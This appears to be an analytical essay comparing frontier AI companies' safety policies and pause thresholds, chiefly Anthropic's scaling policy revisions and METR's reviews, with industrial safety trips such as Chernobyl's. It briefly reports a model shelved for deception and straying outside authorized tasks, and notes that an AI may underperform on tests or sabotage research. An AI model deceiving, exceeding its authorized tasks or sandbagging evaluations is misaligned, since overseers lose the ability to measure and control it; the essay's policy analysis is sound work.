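The commitment had always been conditional. The 2023 policy said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this clause, so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, who trace this history in a footnote, conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, but that people could easily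 get the impression it had irrevocably committed itself.

That impression was understandable, since the policy stated the commitment in its opening sentence and the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct it, and they list the resulting loss of trust among the harms of the change. They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while pausing would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have moved others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, along with a justification for going ahead, will not have that effect. Other companies might also use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

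They still came to a more favorable view, mainly because version 3.0 added Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals. They noted, though, that the company would still effectively be evaluating itself. They also preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody would keep, and they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They report that Anthropic defended the change partly by arguing that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards or a halt.

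Their argument for the change depends on a prediction of what Anthropic would have done, which nobody can now test. They also credited Anthropic with leaving its existing safeguards in place. The Next Web reported in August that the company had loosened its biology safeguards on one public model during the year.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, which any company can do without a policy.

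### What the policies say about rivals

Version 3.0 still makes two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar, but this does not necessarily involve delay.

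The most common situation probably lies between these two. If a rival is a few months behind and nobody outside it knows how good its protections are, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that the rival is safe, so neither promise to delay applies. The second promise also stops applying if even one competitor is careless.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both written that their safeguards may depend on what other developers do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's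 Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopt them. The company wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

| Policy | What lets the company do less | What the company promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor | To consult governments first and explain its case publicly as far as possible |
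| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passing a threshold without equivalent protections | To make the case for government action |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A public acknowledgment and safeguards better than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies not adopting similar protections | Nothing specific in the clause |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Any case except a clear lead or uniformly safe rivals | Board and trust approval, if comparison with rivals plays a major role |

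OpenAI's clause was the strictest of the later ones, because it applied only after a rival had released something dangerous. Google DeepMind's could apply when competitors had only failed to adopt a rule. Anthropic reversed its starting point in 2026. Earlier, as Williams and Freund explain, it began with strong safeguards that it might lower if others did not follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it is clearly ahead. The resulting safeguards might be the same, but Anthropic previously had to announce and defend lowering them, whereas it can now keep weaker ones without doing anything.

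### Longer intervals and a narrower guard

A developer can also leave a threshold unchanged but test for it later. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. At the same time, it extended the interval to six months, saying the short cycle had made teams run frequent tests when they should have been running thorough ones and improving their methods.

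A three-day delay hardly matters, and a rushed test can miss what a model is able to do. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. The company also still had to run a new test whenever effective compute grew fourfold. The longer interval between tests therefore mattered mainly for the gradual improvements a model receives after its main training, which could now go untested for twice as long.

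Anthropic dropped its fixed safety margin in the same revision. Its first policy required tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this, and decided that the science was too immature to say how large the margin should be. It replaced the fixed margin with a requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. The storage tank needed a lower setpoint when its readings were slower, but Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests and removed the fixed margin at the same time.

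Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with biological work, but the results were ambiguous. The company wrote that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The other change from this period narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had always excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and on 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Later that month it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

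Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters is more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal a model in any case. That is a reasonable account of the danger from amateurs. At the automated-research threshold, the concern was sabotage by the AI itself, so theft was mostly irrelevant. But Anthropic made the argument within weeks of having to meet the standard, when it had the most to gain from an easier one. For the automated-research threshold in version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive.

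### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

By early 2026 Anthropic's tests of how well its models could work on their own had mostly saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to measure further gains. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the result in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

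The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the sixteen participants chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the other five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

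One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in the original version of its review, because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the point from an updated version on the understanding that Anthropic would correct its report. It suggested that an accurate summary would say that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up.

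Even 15 such answers are weak evidence, because all 15 people would have ticked the same box if each had seen a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a junior colleague by the summer. METR recommended offering an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1 percent, or letting people write in a number.

The follow-up was biased because Anthropic asked people to reconsider only if their answers implied more risk. Anyone who ticked "unlikely" because they had misread the threshold as harder than it was got no message. Correcting mistakes in only one direction will lower the total even without any pressure. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

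METR also criticized the survey's framing. Its title named the safety level at stake, respondents read in the first line that the survey was a main input for ruling that level in or out, and the key table was headed with capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity led it to doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. It also objected that the survey could miss the danger altogether, because if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously before any model completely replaced a researcher.

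METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this mainly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

The second kind of evidence could not have existed when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. METR's review came out about three months later, in May. Anthropic turned out to be right, according to METR's review, but its own method would have been poor at distinguishing a safe model from one somewhat past the threshold. The terms of the review also favored Anthropic, which could have vetoed its publication. METR wanted that power limited to removing confidential information. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing.

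### The threshold is met

By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The company's Risk Report that month concluded that AI had sped up its research progress, but by less than a factor of two. METR examined this claim with access to an unredacted copy of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

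According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up 1.97 times. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for anyone to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that a parallel METR study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold already looked crossed.

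Whether the threshold has been crossed then depends on the baseline. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had come mostly from causes other than AI. Including those causes in the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, because the later acceleration then has to double an already fast pace. Anthropic's policy called for comparison with both kinds of baseline, which is careful, but two people can follow it and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

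Outsiders could check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about the risk.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to tell investors about serious risks. The company changed its view of the threshold within two weeks.

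| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models |

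Zinner explains that the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allowed Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is a strength, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind the improvement is already over, and a company that waits for proof will act too late. But nobody outside the company can test an expectation. The filing did not specify the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

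Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied, and that more reports would follow. Under its policy, the consequences of meeting it were work programs, including unusually ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development so that other AI could search the logs for threats, and systematic checks on the models' behavior and inner workings. The company had launched the security research by April. It had also finished another planned measure early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by building an automated system to find ways around its weapons filters and comparing the results with those of outside testers who are rewarded for finding them.

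None of these measures is a pause. The same finding would have had heavier consequences under Anthropic's 2025 policy. If a model dramatically accelerated progress, that policy required at least security strong enough to stop theft by states, although Anthropic could have invoked its exception for cases where rivals were careless. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended that level of security to the industry but does not commit to adopting it alone.

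This outcome gives some support to both sides of the argument over version 3.0. Anthropic declared a threshold met within nine months of removing the heaviest penalty for doing so, as one would expect if the penalty had discouraged candor. But the declaration did not stop any work. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down.

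The clause on rivals could in principle still require a delay. Under version 3.0, a model counts as "highly capable" if it meets the same standard of two years' progress in one, so Anthropic would meet half of the condition by expecting to have such a model soon. The other half is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, which Anthropic is unlikely to find with OpenAI and Google close behind.

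### Work that did stop

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called "Model 2", apparently more powerful than the best model it was selling, and said it did not plan to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned behavior in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. A company can still use an unreleased model in its own laboratories, where automated research happens.

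OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training in August and September. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal report that Reuters drew on described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the same month.

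OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a measurable fault, while it worked on the next model. Anthropic's research threshold measures the speed of research across the whole company, so Anthropic would have to slow that work down, not just withhold a single model, to get back below the limit.

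## How far plant trips and AI pause triggers are alike

The argument from plant trips to AI takes three steps:

1. People under pressure from schedules or competitors defeat stops that they control.
2. AI developers control their own pause triggers.
3. Developers should therefore find those triggers hard to alter.

All three need qualifying, and the last needs it most.

### Pressure and the stops people control

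Accident reports leave out harmless bypasses, so they can't show how often people under pressure defeat a trip. Chernobyl is probably the best-known example, but it is weak evidence that pressure leads people to do this, because the rules allowed most of the bypasses and none appears to have been decisive. At Three Mile Island, the crew had no production left to protect when they cut the injection. There is better evidence from the Institute chemical plant, where operators wanted to get a unit running, and from the German workshops, where most operators who were asked thought that defeating guards helped the company. These cases support a narrower claim, that people often defeat a stop that gets in the way of work they believe to be safe, usually without causing an accident.

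Companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. In the month it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, the first long stage of building one, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

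The delay showed restraint, but it is weak evidence about triggers because no threshold caused it. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted it. Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and it will judge for itself whether to resume. Similarly, an operator who stops the tank's pump at 7 meters to check a valve is being careful, but the trip is meant to stop the pump when the operator would rather keep filling.

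In the same announcement, Anthropic said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Reuters report attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competition with other laboratories. Amodei answered that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

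### What developers control

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy METR studied for the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, and each company sets its own.

But outsiders can object when a developer changes a threshold in public, which they usually can't do when an operator clips on a wire. Anthropic numbers and dates each version of its policy and usually gives reasons for changes, so Williams and Freund could publish a criticism of version 3.0 within weeks. METR has reviewed the company's conclusions about automated research, and Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Nobody at Bayer wrote down the bypass at Institute, so nobody outside the unit could object to it.

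Openness lets outsiders see how a threshold is controlled and object to a new one, but it doesn't let them block the change. NASA's waivers were also documented and reviewed.

Control of the measurement matters as much as control of the limit. If Anthropic could not change its thresholds but still ran and interpreted the tests, it would have a strong incentive to conclude that a model fell just short of them. Anthropic itself used this point to defend version 3.0. So whoever locks the limit also has to take the measurement away from the people the limit would stop.

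### Limits set in ignorance

Some limits should be changed. Chernobyl's minimum of 15 rods was too low, and locking it in would have preserved the mistake. Anthropic's first thresholds may also need to change, because it wrote them in 2023, when nobody had tested a model anywhere near them.

Amodei makes the same point about laws in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were clear in general terms, but nobody knew how they would appear or how to test for them. Rules written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

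A control has to prevent people from loosening a safety limit on their own authority when it is about to stop them. It need not prevent them from tightening one, as the Soviet authorities did after 1986 when they raised the required reactivity margin. A rule could let AI developers tighten a pause threshold at will and require outside consent to loosen it, though they would argue about which changes count as loosening.

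### When stopping alone makes things worse

A harder objection, which Anthropic gave when it dropped its commitment to pause, is that a careful company that stops by itself may let less careful ones take the lead. Chernobyl's emergency shutdown, or scram, is a fair comparison because it too could add to the danger.

But the scram did this only when the margin was low, and the effect of a lone pause should likewise depend on its timing. A company two years ahead of its rivals could pause for six months and keep its lead, while one six weeks ahead could not.

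Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent if the careful company leads, 5 percent if a careless rival leads, and 1 percent if everybody pauses. If the careful company stops alone, it persuades everyone else to stop with probability p, and otherwise the rival takes the lead. The risk is then 5 − 4p percent, so stopping alone lowers it only if p is above three-quarters, and few people would put p that high.

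But a pause trigger is supposed to act when a company cannot show that its own model is safe. Its own risk might then be 5 percent as well, in which case stopping would reduce the risk for any p above zero. The company would also have the least evidence at that point for its claim to be the careful one.

After Chernobyl, engineers kept the scram, but they rebuilt the control rods and avoided running the reactor in the state in which the scram malfunctioned. The equivalent for AI would be a pause that applies to every developer at once, so that nobody gains a lead from it. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure "universal compliance".

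*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since voluntarily delayed work. But those delays lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a company could stop for a year without losing its competitive position.

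An American law would also leave the same problem unsolved between countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei wants to slow down instead, while the United States keeps its export controls and seeks coordination with China. A worldwide stop would need a way to check that everyone obeyed. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's research institute wanted to help build the systems "that a credible slowdown or pause would require", which implies that nobody has them yet.

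### Amodei's proposals for a law

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines what a law should contain. Parekh (2026) summarizes its five principles in the newsletter article *AI*.

| Principle | What the law would do | Nearest equivalent in a plant |
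|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | A hazard review before start-up |
| Testing and auditing | Let agencies or licensed testers examine models, and let the government block a release or a training run | A regulator's permission to start or restart |
| Embedded evaluators | Put outsiders with employee-like access inside each company | Inspectors on site |
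| Speed limit | Impose a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a new model helps build the next | An interlock with a timer |
| Pacing | Let a qualified agency block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards | A trip whose setpoint the operator cannot change |

These go well beyond what Amodei proposed in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block the *deployment* of a dangerous model. He based that proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft designs before airlines may fly them, though he thought the most powerful systems might later look more like weaponizable nuclear material and need stricter rules. An unfinished airliner harms nobody outside the factory, but a developer can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before releasing it. The November plan also covers training and internal use, which moves it from regulating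 products toward regulating plants.

The speed limit is the most unusual of the five, because it works without anyone measuring how dangerous a model is. It replaces a disputed judgment with a fixed wait, much as the NRC did after Three Mile Island when it required injection to run for at least 20 minutes. The wait limits how fast AI can compound its own improvements. A 14-day wait would allow a company at most 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which would allow little more than one generation a year.

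At today's pace, Anthropic's 14-day limit will mostly add a short delay, since a generation of models takes much longer than that to build. The limit would start to matter if AI development sped up out of control. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a new model and what counts as helping.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules, or the regulator, to serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sacks made this charge against the November plan. He argued that a large company with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but businesses that adapt many small models for their own use could not.

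That objection would be strong against a law that covered everybody. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply only to models capable of catastrophic harm, and its revenue and spending thresholds are meant to limit it to very large developers. Exempting everyone else has a drawback, though. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The objection would be strong again if lawmakers dropped the size thresholds, or set them so low that a young competitor bore the full cost of compliance just as it began to catch up.

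Critics who favor regulation worry instead about the role of the leading AI companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks the government should regulate AI rather than leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic.

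Some of Amodei's proposals would not suit Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly a floor, which states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted cheap, predictable rules would ask for the opposite on both points. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its framework, left states free only on matters outside the safety functions covered by federal law, so the company has moved away from a position that would have suited it better. Mowshowitz supports both of Amodei's points but considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". On that view, a law modeled on what Anthropic already does would be too weak even if everyone had acted in good faith.

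This problem can arise without self-interest. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC and the reactor's supplier shared a false belief about what a full pressurizer meant, so the regulator did not catch the supplier's mistake. An AI agency that took its tests and thresholds from the companies would probably overlook the same risks they do.

So far there is no regulation to capture. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks without a new law after Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

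### Where the comparison fails

The storage tank's trip works on a length in meters, a unit nobody disputes. AI had a similar measure for a while. Caputo (2025) explains that when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, regulators could track the computing power each company used, which roughly predicted what the model would be able to do. That link weakens as developers find other ways to improve models. Amodei considered limits on computing power in September and now prefers capability thresholds because they reward making a model safer. Outsiders can count computing power, while capabilities matter more but are much harder to measure.

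The AI Futures Project proposes a single index of capability. Some of the tests would be private so that companies cannot train for them, and third parties would run the evaluations on internal models. The project accepts that such measures are imperfect proxies for risk. An AI system may also affect its own measurement, for example by doing worse on a test than it could.

AI pause triggers also lack an analyzed damage limit. An engineer can calculate the setpoint for a tank's trip because the level at which the tank overflows is known. Nobody has shown that harm begins when AI doubles the pace of progress, rather than at 1.5 or 4 times the pace. Even if a doubling were the right limit, measurement error would require a much lower setpoint. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic had an upper bound of 3, so the true speedup could be 1.5 times the reading. A trip would need a setpoint of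 about 1.3 to act before the true speedup reached 2, and a lower one to allow for the months that testing takes. Anthropic had probably passed 1.3 by the summer.

The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, an AI developer's policy, comes closer to this engineering habit. It sets its test-score limits low "to err on the side of safety", because the developer regards simple benchmarks as only an approximate guide to dangerous abilities. The developer also plans to forecast how much computing power would take a model past those limits.

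When an AI model crosses a threshold, nothing shuts down automatically; people read a report, hold meetings and decide what to do. Stopping a training run also leaves finished models in use, much as a reactor scram stops the chain reaction but leaves decay heat. The lack of an automatic trip would be fatal at a plant minutes from a dangerous level. It matters less if a company approaches its limit over months, because people can still decide in time, provided someone is required to make the decision.

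The last difference is the effect on rivals. A refinery that shuts down may lose customers to another refinery, but the other refinery doesn't become more likely to explode. An AI developer that stops may make its competitors' models more influential, and possibly more dangerous if those competitors hurry to take advantage.

### The closest match is the reactivity margin

Because of these differences, a pause trigger is much more like Chernobyl's operating reactivity margin than like the turbine trip there or the interlock at Institute. The margin was a written limit that depended on people to notice it and act, whereas the trip and the interlock were working devices that somebody disabled.

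Chernobyl's reactivity margin and Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of progress are both slow to measure and imprecise. In the 1992 IAEA report, INSAG questioned the whole concept of the margin because the same number of equivalent rods could describe a safe arrangement or a useless one. Anthropic's threshold had a similar weakness because progress can double for reasons other than AI. The company later addressed this by adding a condition about the cause.

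People also treated doubtful readings in similar ways. The crew at Chernobyl doubted the computer's figure and kept the reactor running, and Anthropic rechecked only the survey answers that implied more risk. Neither episode shows bad faith, but in both, the people who wanted to continue also judged the doubtful readings.

The match is imperfect, because physicists could work out Chernobyl's margin afterward and calculate what a scram would have done, and nobody can yet do that for an AI threshold. The crew also could not change the minimum margin of 15 rods. Anthropic writes the limit, takes the reading and runs the process, so it combines the roles of the crew, the designers and much of the regulator.

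### Which plant controls carry over

Outside approval is the control with the most support. INSAG wrote that independent review, with formal approval of changes to the design and procedures, would have gone "a long way towards averting the accident altogether". Amodei's plan gives the power to approve to a government agency. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a single national project to build AI, proposes a board of technical experts authorized by Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. Both leadership and technical staff could also call an emergency pause. Embedded evaluators can usefully report what they see, as METR does, but on their own they have no power to approve or refuse. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic's board should have to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, which would slow a hasty decision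 but leave it inside the company.

A key-holder must also be able to refuse. INSAG thought a regulator needs independence, proper resources, government backing and enforcement powers to resist pressure for production. An AI regulator would need the same, along with staff who understand the models well enough to disagree with the people who built them.

Recording the date of and reason for each change is the easiest control to transfer, and developers already do this in part. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. A plant would normally review a change before making it. Freezing a threshold while a company is testing a model against it would also help, because nobody could then change the limit after seeing the results. Nobody appears to have proposed this for AI.

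Nobody seems to be proposing time-limited exceptions either. American reactor licenses limit how long a safety system can be out of service, but the clauses that let AI companies lower their safeguards in response to reckless rivals appear to have no such limit. A developer that lowered its safeguards because of a competitor could keep them low long after the competitor improved. If the exception expired after, say, 90 days, the company would have to make its case again, preferably to someone outside the company. The waiting periods don't do this, because they limit the use of a new model, not how long an exemption lasts.

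Compensating measures have several advocates. OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals included one, a promise to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and Freund count Anthropic's Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap as partial compensation for the lost commitment to pause, but they wanted the company to promise a minimum budget or number of staff for the Roadmap's goals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes that the government give companies incentives to reallocate their resources if automated AI research passes a set threshold.

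In a plant, whatever replaces a trip has to reduce the same risk. A worker standing beside the tank, for example, can stop the pump. A Risk Report tells people about the danger and may lead somebody to act, but it cannot stop the process itself. Extra security staff are a better substitute if the threat is theft of the model, but they do less to protect against a model that pursues its own goals.

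The last control is a default to stop when a reading is in doubt. Anthropic's 2025 policy included one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require an affirmative safety case before each new stage of development. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before exceeding each shared capability limit. According to Parekh, though, they named no government role or means of enforcement.

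The default can easily be the opposite. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require developers to submit their models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The equivalent on the storage tank would be a valve that stays open when the cable breaks.

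Reversing that default would create false trips. An agency with too few testers would delay safe models, and the companies would press for exemptions, as plant operators do when a trip keeps activating for no reason. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, it thinks direct government testing could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.
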